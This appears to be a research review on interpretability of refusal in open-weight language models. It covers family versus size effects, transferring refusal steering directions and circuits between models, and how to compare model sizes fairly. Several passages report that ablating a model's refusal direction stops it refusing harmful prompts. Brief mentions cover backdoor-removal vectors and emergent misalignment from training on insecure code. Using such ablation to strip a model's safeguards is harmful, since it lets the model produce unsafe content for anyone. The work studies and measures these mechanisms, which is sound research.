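If training shapes refusal more than size does, models from the same developer should behave alike even when their sizes differ. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report this pattern in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts and used two judge models to classify each reply, measuring how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to harmful ones.

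On a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%, and both almost never produced unsafe content. Qwen models consistently refused few harmless prompts. The gap between families was clearer on another set, where Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8%.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion. Al Hasan and Biswas tested the variation between families against the variation within them. The p-values were 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for producing unsafe content, so neither difference meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The Llama figures also come from generations of almost the same size, so they are better evidence that a developer's approach persists over time than that size has no effect.

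That persistence seems to depend on the subject. Al Hasan and Biswas found Qwen's behaviour steady across generations, whereas Frank found large changes on topics that are politically sensitive in China. A developer can change how its models handle one subject without changing its general safety policy.

One comparison in the audit nearly holds architecture and size fixed. DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter R1 model by training a mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples from a larger model. The R1 model produced unsafe content for 29.7% of the harmful prompts in one set, compared with 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics version had extra pretraining, so later training may not explain the whole gap, but the number of parameters can't explain it.

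Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, compared how 16 models word their refusals. They sent the models 200 harmful prompts and used a judge model to mark features such as apologies, moral criticism and offers of other help. Llama 3.1's 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points per feature. When the team reran the same prompts on 13 of the models, the average change was 3.0 points, so the 2.4-point difference could easily be noise.

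The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 differed by 8.7 points, well above that level. The largest difference was in apologies, which appeared in 14% of the smaller model's refusals and 61% of the larger one's. The frequency of apologies changed even more between generations of commercial models, falling from over 90% of refusals in the early-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study to at most 4% in those from early 2026.

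Size affects the Llama and Qwen pairs differently, and Li and colleagues suggest that specific training methods may explain such inconsistencies. Meta released its two models in the same generation, while Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen model through distillation and the larger one through a longer process. Training both Qwen3 base models in the same way would show whether the difference in apologies remains.

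## Can a finding be carried from a small model to a large one?

A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter model can work in a 70-billion-parameter model about as well as the larger model's own direction, once researchers translate it with a linear map between the two models' activations. How well it works depends mainly on which prompts they use to fit the map. Circuits are harder to transfer between sizes, and the study that tried it did not test refusal.

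### Repeating a method or carrying its result

Researchers who compare model sizes usually compute a new refusal direction in each model and check that it affects refusal. This shows that the method works at both sizes, but the experiment on the large model does not use the result from the small one.

Carrying a finding means taking a vector, feature or list of components from one model and using it in another. Researchers can't copy a vector between models of different widths, such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, and Llama-3.1-70B, whose residual stream has 8,192. Copying would fail even between models of equal width, because each model learns its own coordinates, and the seventh coordinate in one has no particular relation to the seventh in another.

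### Translating a refusal direction

Armstrong and colleagues tried to translate directions between every ordered pair of their 11 models. For each pair, they ran the source model (where the direction comes from) and the target model (where they use it) on the same 5,400 ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics, programming and law. They recorded the last-token activations in both models at the same relative depth and scaled each one to length 1.

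Each question gives a pair of vectors, x from the source and y from the target. After subtracting the averages from both, ridge regression finds the matrix W that best predicts y from x:

minimise Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large entries in W, which stops the map from relying on patterns supported by little data.

The team then passed the source model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the target's activations and counted refusals of harmless prompts. They used the working strength of the target's own direction, so both directions pushed equally hard. Their main measure is recovery:

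recovery = (refusal with carried direction − refusal without steering) / (refusal with own direction − refusal without steering)

Suppose a target refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried one. Recovery is then (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%.

Any large change to a model's activations might alter its replies, so the experiment also included three control directions of equal length. These were a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the target model's own direction, and a random direction from the source model, transferred through the map fitted on ordinary questions.

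The table gives average recovery in percent. Mistral-7B served only as a source, because its own direction has too little effect to compare against. That leaves 100 pairs for addition and 90 for ablation, which also excludes Gemma-2-27B as a target.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery, addition | Recovery, ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 71 |
| Ordinary questions, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102 | not reported |
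| Ordinary questions, 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts | 102 | 82 |
| The 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts alone | 101 | 79 |
| Ordinary questions, harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88 | 78 |
| School mathematics problems alone | 2 | 4 |
| Control: random source direction, carried | 0 | 2 |
| Control: random direction | 1 | −1 |

A map fitted on ordinary questions carries about half of the effect (95% interval: 37% to 70%). Adding 32 prompts to the fit makes the carried direction as effective as the target model's own. For example, the team carried a direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked the larger model to name three jobs in computer programming. With the first map, the model listed the jobs as usual. When the map was also fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, the model refused in the same words as it did with its own direction.

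Size made almost no difference to these results. With the extra prompts in the map, the direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across families and was unrelated to the gap in parameter count. Under the map fitted on ordinary questions, recovery depended more on the target model than on the size gap, with averages from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B.

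The 54% figure depends somewhat on the strength chosen. The working strength may be barely enough for the target's own direction, so a slightly weaker direction can lose much of its effect. In a single run over the full range of strengths, recovery was 67% with ordinary questions and 95% when all the harmful and harmless prompts were added.

The extra prompts improved ablation less, because one direction has to fit every layer of the target model. Carrying over a separate direction for each layer raised recovery to 101%. The target models then refused 9% of harmful prompts, compared with 8% after ablation of their own per-layer directions.

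Source size did matter for another tool, a direction that picks out correct answers to school science questions. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more of the target's gain, while the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target. A good map can't make up for a weak direction in the source, and in those two models the direction hardly improves on ordinary scoring and in one it lowers accuracy.

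### What the map has to cover

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences between maps to the prompts used to fit them. A map can translate a direction only if those prompts vary along that direction.

Suppose two models represent requests using the same two coordinates, one for subject and one for harmfulness. A perfect map from the source model to the target would leave every vector unchanged, including the source's refusal direction, (3, 4). But suppose the map is fitted by ridge regression on ordinary questions, which differ in subject but are all equally harmless. These questions contain no information about how to map the harmfulness coordinate, so the ridge penalty sets that part of the map to zero. The refusal direction then becomes (3, 0), which points towards a subject instead of towards refusal.

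The coverage score c is the fraction of the source direction's length that remains after each part of it shrinks according to how little the fitting prompts vary along it. In the example, c is 3/5, or 0.6. The team proves that, if the two models' activations have a linear relation on the prompts involved, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

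The factor κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the example it is 1, so sin θ is at most 0.8 and θ is at most about 53 degrees, which is also the actual angle between (3, 0) and (3, 4). Adding a few harmful prompts that vary along the second coordinate might make the map turn (3, 4) into (3, 3.9). Coverage would then rise to 0.98, and the two directions would be less than one degree apart. The first map would have mapped a refusal direction of (0, 4) to (0, 0).

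The measured scores fit this account. Coverage of the refusal direction averaged 0.46 when the map was fitted on mathematics problems, 0.88 when it was fitted on ordinary questions, and 0.995 when all the harmful and harmless prompts were added. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. Assuming a linear relation also seems reasonable, since a nonlinear map predicted the target's activations only slightly better.

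Coverage doesn't identify the best source model. Among pairs that used the same map of ordinary questions, it had no correlation with recovery, because κ differs between pairs and the team can't compute κ without the target's true relation to the source. Instead, they chose the source whose mapped activations changed the target's predictions least when substituted for the target's own on ordinary prompts. This raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

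A researcher must also know which prompts trigger the behaviour. This is easy for refusal, but harder for a behaviour whose triggers nobody has identified. Even for refusal, a small sample of prompts can give poor results. The worst draw of 16 prompts of each kind recovered only 44%.

### Does transfer show a shared mechanism?

Transferring a refusal direction from one model to another saves little work, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Running the target model on 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts is enough to compute its own direction, which recovers 97% of the full effect. They therefore value the transfer mainly as evidence for their conclusion that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models.

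This conclusion is stronger than the 102% result supports, because a source with no means of refusing anything could still give 100% recovery. Suppose the source contains only one number, which is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. A list of forbidden words could produce it. The best linear map from this number to the target's activations sends 0 to the target's average activation on harmless prompts and 1 to its average on harmful prompts. The difference between these averages is the target's own refusal direction, so recovery is 100%.

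The same thing can happen with a real source model whenever its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts. Mistral-7B, which rarely refuses even harmful prompts, comes close to the imaginary case. Yet when the map included all the harmful and harmless prompts, every run from every source, including Mistral-7B, recovered at least 67%. A model can therefore supply a working refusal direction without having much of a refusal mechanism.

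Results from Phi-3-mini also suggest that the map reproduces the target's own direction. The maps use activations scaled to length 1. When the team computed Phi-3-mini's own direction from scaled activations, ablating it left 81% of harmful prompts refused, compared with 13% for the direction computed from unscaled activations. Directions carried into Phi-3-mini failed in the same way, and adding harmful and harmless prompts to the map made them worse.

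The team passed random source directions only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. Passing them through the map fitted on data that includes harmful prompts would be a useful further control, because in the one-number example every possible source direction maps onto the target's refusal direction.

The lower figure, 54%, is arguably the better evidence that the models are alike. The map fitted on ordinary questions had no set of harmful requests to learn the contrast from, but it carried about half the effect, while random directions carried none. This suggests that different models relate harmfulness to the other things they represent, such as subject matter, in similar ways.

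Even perfect transfer from ordinary questions would not show whether two models use the same circuits to refuse. Suppose a single head in a small model adds 4 units to the refusal direction, while ten heads in a large model add 0.4 units each. The activations after those heads can correspond perfectly, so the direction transfers in full. But removing one head would stop refusal in the small model and barely affect it in the large one. Frank found that the strongest single heads differ between models of one family, which is compatible with full transfer of the direction.

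The transfer results therefore show that the models have similar representations and that the direction has similar effects in each, but not that the same circuit computes the direction. Armstrong and colleagues say they did not test circuits.

### Other attempts to carry directions

Earlier work on refusal covered only small models. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, both for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase. Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps between models on data from each task, so the data would have covered each task well, but their results can't show whether directions still work when transferred between models of very different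 sizes.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that directions transferred from another model work for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' own data, however, the two target models below this size recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect.

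The different measures may explain the disagreement. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes Agarwal's measure as a win rate, which counts whether steering has an effect at all. Over 20 ordered pairs of five models, carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and the targets' own directions 68.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference. If very small models are hard to steer with any direction, their win rates will be low even when translation works perfectly. Recovery corrects for this by dividing the carried direction's effect by that of the target's own direction. For example, Llama-3.2-1B responds weakly to its own refusal direction, so a carried direction needs to cause refusal of only about half the harmless prompts to reach 100% recovery.

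Directions for other behaviours have also transferred between models of very different sizes. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B express less doubt while it reasons, and mapped it to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened their output by 30% to 35%, compared with 30% in the source model, while random source directions put through the same maps lengthened it. The strength needed tuning for each target, and all the models lost accuracy on a harder set of problems. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report that a direction affecting harmful uses of software tools transferred from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, using a map fitted only on benign tool-use prompts.

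*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the least favourable results. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to write insecure code, and they then also inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own direction for this behaviour made the behaviour less frequent in all four. Random directions of the same length had little effect in three of them, but the result for Gemma-2-2B depended on which random direction Syed used.

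Directions carried between models through ridge regression also reduced the behaviour in six of 12 ordered pairs. The direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the number of Llama-3.2-1B's answers containing code from 79 to 33 out of 115. But in all six pairs, at least one type of control direction had at least half as much effect. Syed concludes that the carried directions change behaviour without specifically targeting it.

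The length of the carried vectors may be part of the reason. Random vectors had almost no effect on Llama-3.2-1B when they were as long as its own direction, but a large effect when they were as long as the carried vectors. The carried vectors were therefore probably much longer than the model's own direction, and adding a long enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model's answers. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same length for carried directions and the model's own.

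The behaviours being tested also differ. Syed's carried directions count as successful when something disappears from the answers, which general disruption can cause, but a random push is much less likely to produce a coherent refusal. These explanations are tentative, but they suggest that Syed's result doesn't contradict the refusal results. It shows that a change in behaviour is weak evidence of transfer without controls.

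Another transfer may have failed because the map between the models was trained on too little text in the relevant languages. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred directions that change the language of a model's output. For a Czech–English direction, Gemma-2-2B's own version succeeded in 42% of cases, while the version transferred from Gemma-2-9B succeeded in 2%. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in a large sample of web text, which fits this explanation.

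Chen and colleagues also transferred whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) between models of different sizes. They found that starting from a small model's SAE can halve the compute needed to train one on a larger model. The need for further training suggests that the features match only approximately. Armstrong and colleagues have not tested whether refusal features survive the transfer.

Layers also match only approximately. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used a learned map to select which source layers to combine for each target layer, in 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers mostly matched early ones and late layers late ones, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. Restricting each target layer to one source layer made the match worse. A component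 at a relative depth of 0.5 in a small model may therefore have no counterpart at exactly that depth in a larger one.

### Carrying a circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which components of a larger model matter for a task from those that matter in a smaller one. They used attribution patching to score every attention head and MLP block in the smaller model. Llama-3.2-1B has 528 of these components and Llama-3.2-3B has 700, so a table of 528 × 700 learned weights converts the smaller model's scores into predicted scores for the larger one.

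To learn the weights without knowing the larger model's circuit, the team turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1 and changes the component's activation to

m · clean + (1 − m) · corrupted

The clean activation comes from a normal prompt, and the corrupted one from a matched prompt without the information needed for the task. If a component's clean activation is 5, its corrupted activation is 1 and m is 0.75, it becomes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. Training adjusts the table so that the larger model gives nearly its normal output while the average m stays low, which leaves m high for the components that matter to the task and low for the others.

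The six tasks are naming the recipient of an object in a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions, adding, subtracting, and answering two sets of school science questions. Refusal is not among them. In the strictest test, the table is trained on five tasks and then used to predict the circuit for the sixth. Training and testing on the same task gives weaker evidence of correspondence, because the table can learn which components of the larger model matter almost regardless of the smaller model's scores.

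To evaluate a prediction, the team keeps more and more of the highest-scoring components, measures the share of normal performance that remains at each circuit size, and averages the results. A score of 1 means normal performance at every size, and scores can exceed 1 because some circuits do better than the full model. An untrained table scores about 0.25.

The largest comparison across model pairs uses the multiple-choice questions. "Direct" is the score of a circuit the team found in the larger model, and "carried" is the best score from any of their training setups. They report recovery as carried divided by direct. We calculated the last column, which is not in the paper, from their rounded results by subtracting the untrained table's score from both numbers before dividing.

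| Smaller and larger model | Direct | Carried | Reported recovery | Recovery above untrained table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.51 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.46 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 1.07 | 0.30 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.37 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.33 | 29% | 6% |

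The method does well for only one pair of models, both of them small. A circuit carried from a small Llama model to a mid-sized one recovers about a third of the possible gain over an untrained table. In Qwen2.5 it recovers very little, even between models of similar size, so the difference in size can't be the only obstacle.

Carried circuits score about the same in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Reported recovery falls in the larger model because the direct circuit is much better there. This counts against one explanation the team suggests for why carried circuits can beat direct ones, which is that attribution gives cleaner results in smaller models. On these questions, attribution works far better in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one. On addition and subtraction, the direct circuits in the 3-billion-parameter model score no better than an untrained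 table, so beating them shows little.

Even so, some information does carry over between the two smallest Llama models. When the team trained the table on the other five tasks, the carried circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for direct ones. Shuffling the smaller model's scores before using the table lowered the result on every task, to between 0.25 and 0.40, so those scores do help. Matching components by relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task, so depth isn't enough to find a component's counterpart.

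Shao and colleagues also report that circuits often transfer more easily from a larger model to a smaller one than the reverse, but their evidence is limited. On tasks left out of training, transfer from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 1-billion one scored 0.44 on average, the same as in the other direction, and the two tests used different attribution methods.

Findings about refusal could be harder to carry to a larger model than findings about these tasks. The method scores each component separately, and removing a single head rarely affects refusal, so the scores may not show which heads belong to the circuit. A refusal direction avoids this problem by combining the heads' contributions, which may be why it carries between sizes much more easily.

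## How should two model sizes be compared?

A fair comparison requires changing as little as possible besides model size, repeating every search in each model, and examining what the models write as well as their internal scores. None of the studies described so far meets all three requirements. Gemma-2, which comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, illustrates how a researcher could meet them and which false conclusions each one prevents.

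### Choosing the models and prompts

The models should come from the same release and have similar training. Google pretrained the two smaller Gemma-2 models with distillation but not the largest, so the main comparison should be between those two.

Each model must also refuse harmful requests before anyone intervenes on it. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a model that hardly refuses for one whose refusal mechanism is hard to find. Before any intervention, the three Gemma-2 models each refused about nine in ten harmful prompts.

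Armstrong and colleagues required a baseline refusal rate of at least 50%. They also required a model's own refusal direction to raise refusal of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points, because percentages calculated by dividing by a very small effect are unstable. Even with this rule, Llama-3.2-1B, whose own direction adds only about 50 points, was the target in six of the eight weakest transfers out of the 500 that used 16 prompts of each kind.

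Every model size should be tested on the same prompts, and each sensitive prompt needs a closely matched control. Frank pairs "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" with "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?", which keeps the wording and seriousness similar. The number of pairs also matters, because the leading candidate head in Llama-3.2-3B moved from layer 13 with 16 pairs to layer 27 with 120. If a researcher tested a small model on 16 pairs and a large one on 120, the mechanism could seem to move towards the output as models grow.

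Even with the same prompts, the tests differ slightly between model sizes, because Frank's scores depend on a continuation that each model generated. The Gemma-2 models share a tokenizer, so a researcher could score each model on both its own continuations and the other model's. If a head's influence fell with size on only one set of continuations, the difference in text would be the likely cause.

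### Searching each model separately

Comparing models at a single depth can support almost any conclusion about size, depending on the depth chosen. The table shows the highest percentage of harmless prompts that each Gemma-2 model refused at each of three relative depths, across the five strengths that Armstrong and colleagues tried.

| Relative depth | 2B | 9B | 27B | What a researcher would conclude from this depth alone |
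|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 56 | 100 | Steering gets easier with size |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Size makes no difference |
| 0.75 | 100 | 98 | 63 | Steering gets harder with size |

Models of different sizes should each be tested at the same set of relative depths and compared at their best one. The depths need to cover most of the model, since Qwen2.5-72B responded at only one of the three depths tested. Trying every layer instead would favor larger models, because the best of Gemma-2-27B's 46 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of Gemma-2-2B's 26. Testing the chosen layer on new prompts removes this advantage.

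Steering strength should also be varied, for the same reason. If the Gemma-2 models were tested only at a strength of 0.1, only the largest would appear steerable. Measuring refusal over a range of strengths shows whether a model needs a different strength or responds less at every strength.

The search for attention heads can go wrong in a similar way. Frank used two screens to find candidates in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Direct logit attribution produced a head in layer 77, with a necessity of 1.3%. The other screen, which ranks heads by how much their contribution changes when the prompt's form changes, produced a head in layer 26, with a necessity of 2.0% and slightly negative sufficiency.

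In the comparison of twelve models, the candidate head's relative depth falls with size in Llama but rises in the other families. It falls in Llama because the comparison uses the head in layer 26 of the 70-billion-parameter model. With the head in layer 77, the relative depth would be 0.96 in both the 3- and the 70-billion-parameter models. The choice of head depends on the screen, so a comparison of sizes should use the same screen throughout.

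Researchers can also measure how stable a ranking is within one model. Frank resampled the original prompt pairs 2,000 times with replacement and ranked the heads again each time. The overlap between two top-ten lists was the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In Qwen3-8B, the average overlap was 0.66 for direct logit attribution, so about eight of the ten heads stayed the same, and 0.92 for the directional test.

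New prompts test a ranking of heads more strictly than resampling old ones. The top three heads in Qwen3-8B's directional test remained on top in larger sets of prompts, but about half of those ranked 7th to 20th changed. Reporting how often the same head ranks first within each model would help in a comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. If the top-ranked head in the larger model often changes, its layer is weak evidence of where refusal happens.

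### Random controls and coherent replies

An intervention can change behaviour simply by disturbing the model, and two sizes may tolerate disturbance differently. When Armstrong and colleagues transferred random source-model directions to the ten target models, average refusal of harmless prompts rose from 2% to at most 4% at any strength, far less than with the refusal direction. A comparison of the Gemma-2 models needs separate random directions for each size, with the same norm as that size's refusal direction and added at the same layer.

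The control for removing a head is to remove other heads at a similar depth. In Qwen3-8B, removing the gate candidate weakened the later heads more than removing any of ten random heads did. If the gate candidate were no different from those ten, it would still have a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of having the largest effect. Using 19 random heads would lower that chance to 5%. Frank ran this control in only one model, so it can't show whether the gate stands out less in larger models.

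Ablating the refusal direction can break a model that ablating a random direction leaves intact, so random controls miss some kinds of damage. For example, ablation made Gemma-2-27B's replies repetitive, but a researcher who counted only refusals would conclude that it works equally well in all three Gemma-2 models.

The rule that caught this rejects a model if more than half of its replies are very short or repetitive. It would miss fluent replies that ignore the question, so someone should also read a sample of each model's replies. Researchers should set the rule before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to exclude only the models that don't fit a trend.

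### Counting refusals in the replies

Internal scores and replies can lead to different conclusions, as they did in Gemma-2-2B, where changing all the selected bands of heads barely affected refusals. So even if a head had a smaller internal effect in Gemma-2-9B, that would not show that the larger model's refusals depend less on that head.

Comparing replies to the same prompts before and after an intervention makes the result more precise and rules out differences between prompts as an explanation. People labelled Phi-4-mini's replies to 15 prompts both without an intervention and after the intervention on ten attention heads. Eleven replies changed from a refusal to something else, and none changed in the other direction.

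An automatic count may miss more refusals in one model than in another. When Frank used human labels to correct the automatic counts, the estimated refusal rate rose by about 12 percentage points for Phi-4-mini but only 3 for Qwen3-8B.

An invented example shows how such a correction works. Suppose an automatic judge labels 58% of replies as refusals. People confirm 97% of those, but they also find that 32% of the remaining replies are refusals. The corrected rate is

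0.58 × 0.97 + 0.42 × 0.32 ≈ 0.70

If a second model also refuses 70% of the time but words its refusals more plainly, the judge might count 67%. The uncorrected figures would then differ by nine points even though the two models refuse equally often.

Automatic judges still need to be checked against human labels when they agree with each other. Frank used three language models to sort replies into six categories, and all three agreed on 84.0% of Phi-4-mini's replies and 76.0% of Qwen3-8B's. But when the labels were reduced to refusal or non-refusal, estimated accuracy against human judgement was 88.3% for Phi-4-mini and 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the judges probably shared some of their mistakes.

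The correction also applies only to the overall rates, not to the rates at each steering strength. An intervention can change how a model words its refusals, which can change how many of them a judge misses. For Gemma-2, people would need to label replies from every model size before and after the intervention.

### How much can four pairs show?

Even perfect measurements of two models describe only those two models. The strongest head has a smaller effect in the larger model in all four of Frank's same-generation pairs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely and the pairs were independent, the probability of four falls would be

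(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 6%

Four rises would have been as striking as four falls. If rises and falls are equally likely, the probability of four changes in the same direction is 1/8. The effect rises in the Llama pair, so adding that pair gives four falls in five, although the two Llama models come from different releases. The probability of at least four falls in five pairs is 6/32, or about 19%.

A fall may be more likely than a rise even if refusal works the same way at both sizes. Larger models have more heads, so each may contribute less. The choice of models could also make a fall more likely. If a researcher picks a small model because one head stands out, the corresponding head in a larger relative will usually look weaker, just as the tallest person in a group usually has shorter siblings. This could matter here because the smaller models in three of the four pairs are the ones Frank studied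 in most detail.

The pairs may not be independent either. Two come from Alibaba, which may use similar methods across its Qwen generations. If those two always gave the same result, the four pairs would amount to three coin tosses, and the probability would be 1/8. All four pairs also went through the same sequence of tests, so a flaw in those tests that makes heads look weaker in large models would affect every pair.

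Adding prompts does not solve this problem, because it makes the estimate for each model more precise without adding models. Armstrong and colleagues' 100 pairs for refusal steering, for example, come from only 11 models. The interval around their 54% recovery with ordinary questions is 47% to 59% if they treat the pairs as independent, but 37% to 70% if they resample whole models.

If each pair were independent and equally likely to show a rise or a fall, the chance of five falls in five pairs would be about 3%. A researcher who would accept a trend in either direction would need six pairs to get the same probability. The pairs should come from different developers, and the researcher should choose them before looking for attention heads.

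### When combined results mislead

Measuring many circuits in a few models can also create false patterns. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, a model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the first five again and has to supply the word that followed them. They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and set, which gave 75 circuits.

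Repeated searches often found different circuits, especially in the largest model. For a given set of words, 68% to 73% of connections appeared in all three circuits in the smallest model, compared with 21% to 27% in the largest. The circuits still worked about equally well on each other's test data. A researcher who searched once at each size could therefore find different circuits and wrongly infer different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

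The effect of the method used to score a circuit can also depend on model size. A strict test keeps only the selected connections, while a looser one keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has a selected one. For the connections common to all five sets of words, the looser test raised measured accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An error that grows with model size can hide a real trend or create a false one.

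Makou and colleagues report that model scale explains 92.3% of the variance in measures of circuit performance, compared with 3.4% for word frequency. This does not show that size causes the differences. Before any intervention, the smallest model got only 30% to 67% of the answers right, while the others got at least 92.9%, and the team thinks this baseline gap is probably the main cause. The 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models have similar numbers of possible connections and gave similar results, despite a roughly sixfold difference in size.

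Combining data from the models also produced correlations that reversed or disappeared within each model, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. This happened in 47 of 80 comparisons between a circuit's structure and its performance, and in 66 of 80 between its structure and the model's representations. In one case, the correlation was 0.96 across all the circuits but averaged 0.01 within models.

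The invented figures below show how this could happen in a study of refusal. Each cell gives a head's internal effect, in arbitrary units, and the percentage of refusals that disappear when a researcher removes the head.

| Invented model | Prompt set A | Prompt set B | Prompt set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 and 62% | 8 and 60% | 9 and 58% |
| Mid-sized | 4 and 42% | 5 and 40% | 6 and 38% |
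| Large | 1 and 22% | 2 and 20% | 3 and 18% |

The correlation between the internal effect and the loss of refusals is 0.91 across all nine cells, but within every model a larger internal effect goes with a smaller loss. The combined correlation comes entirely from differences between the models, which could reflect size, training or baseline refusal. Makou and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation for each model as well as the combined one, which would reveal the reversal.

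Their study tests copying and, on a smaller scale, grammatical agreement. It doesn't test refusal, and its largest model is smaller than Gemma-2-2B. The statistical problem is the same for any task, but the amount of variation between searches might differ from task to task.

### Size, family or measurement?

If Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B still differ after all these checks, the difference would count as a size effect provided that similarly trained pairs from several other developers differed in the same direction and models of intermediate size fell in between. The best test would be to apply identical refusal training to base models of several sizes that had the same pretraining, repeating the training several times from each base model. Differences between sizes would then have to exceed differences between repetitions.

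If there were a family effect, Gemma and Llama would differ at similar sizes and continue to differ as both grow. Ablating a single direction stopped all refusals in the two smaller Gemma-2 models but left many in Llama at every size, which looks like a family effect. However, the two larger Llama models also stopped refusing when Armstrong and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer, so at those sizes the difference depends on the ablation method.

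We should suspect that a difference between model sizes is a measurement artefact when an equally reasonable choice of layer, strength, prompts or scoring reverses or removes it. The opposite trends in Gemma-2 at relative depths of 0.25 and 0.75 are an example. It is harder to tell whether the weaker influence of the strongest head in Gemma-2-9B is an artefact. The two Gemma-2 models had similar pretraining, and three other pairs changed in the same direction, but Frank did not divide the effect by each model's baseline gap or test whether the head changes the larger model's replies.

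## What do these results imply for interpretability in general?

Techniques developed on small models have worked on models with 70 billion parameters, but explanations of particular components carry over less reliably. Models of different sizes sometimes implement the same overall algorithm with different heads, features and layers. A safety tool built on a small model therefore needs new measurements on the model it will be used with.

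### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. It is one of the three main claims of *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on image-recognition networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that work on small models may apply directly to larger ones if the hypothesis is true. Otherwise, it argues, researchers may be wasting much of their effort and should study the models they care about or build tools that automate the work.

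*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between weak and strong universality. Weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms but may represent the information differently, while strong universality means that the representations converge too. If only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one model may not fit another. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), found evidence for the weak version but not for the strong one, which it defined as the same core features and circuits arising in all models with similar tasks, data and training methods.

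Refusal doesn't fit this ordering well, because the evidence for similar representations is better than the evidence for similar algorithms. Armstrong and colleagues transferred about half the effect of a refusal direction between models, using a map fitted only on ordinary questions. But nobody has matched a complete refusal circuit between models of two sizes, and the strongest attention heads are often at different depths.

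Even the weak version may fail for some kinds of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares cases where Qwen3-1.7B declines a question with cases where it gives a wrong answer. Only one of the features that make up the direction between them produces the opening word of a refusal, and the causal effect comes through that word. A search of all 32,768 features found no equivalent feature for wrong answers.

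Earlier work on Gemma 2 found the reverse arrangement, in which the model declines by default and features for familiar names suppress this response. The comparison is tentative because the Qwen features come from an SAE trained on the base model and the rankings are correlational. If it holds, the two model families produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

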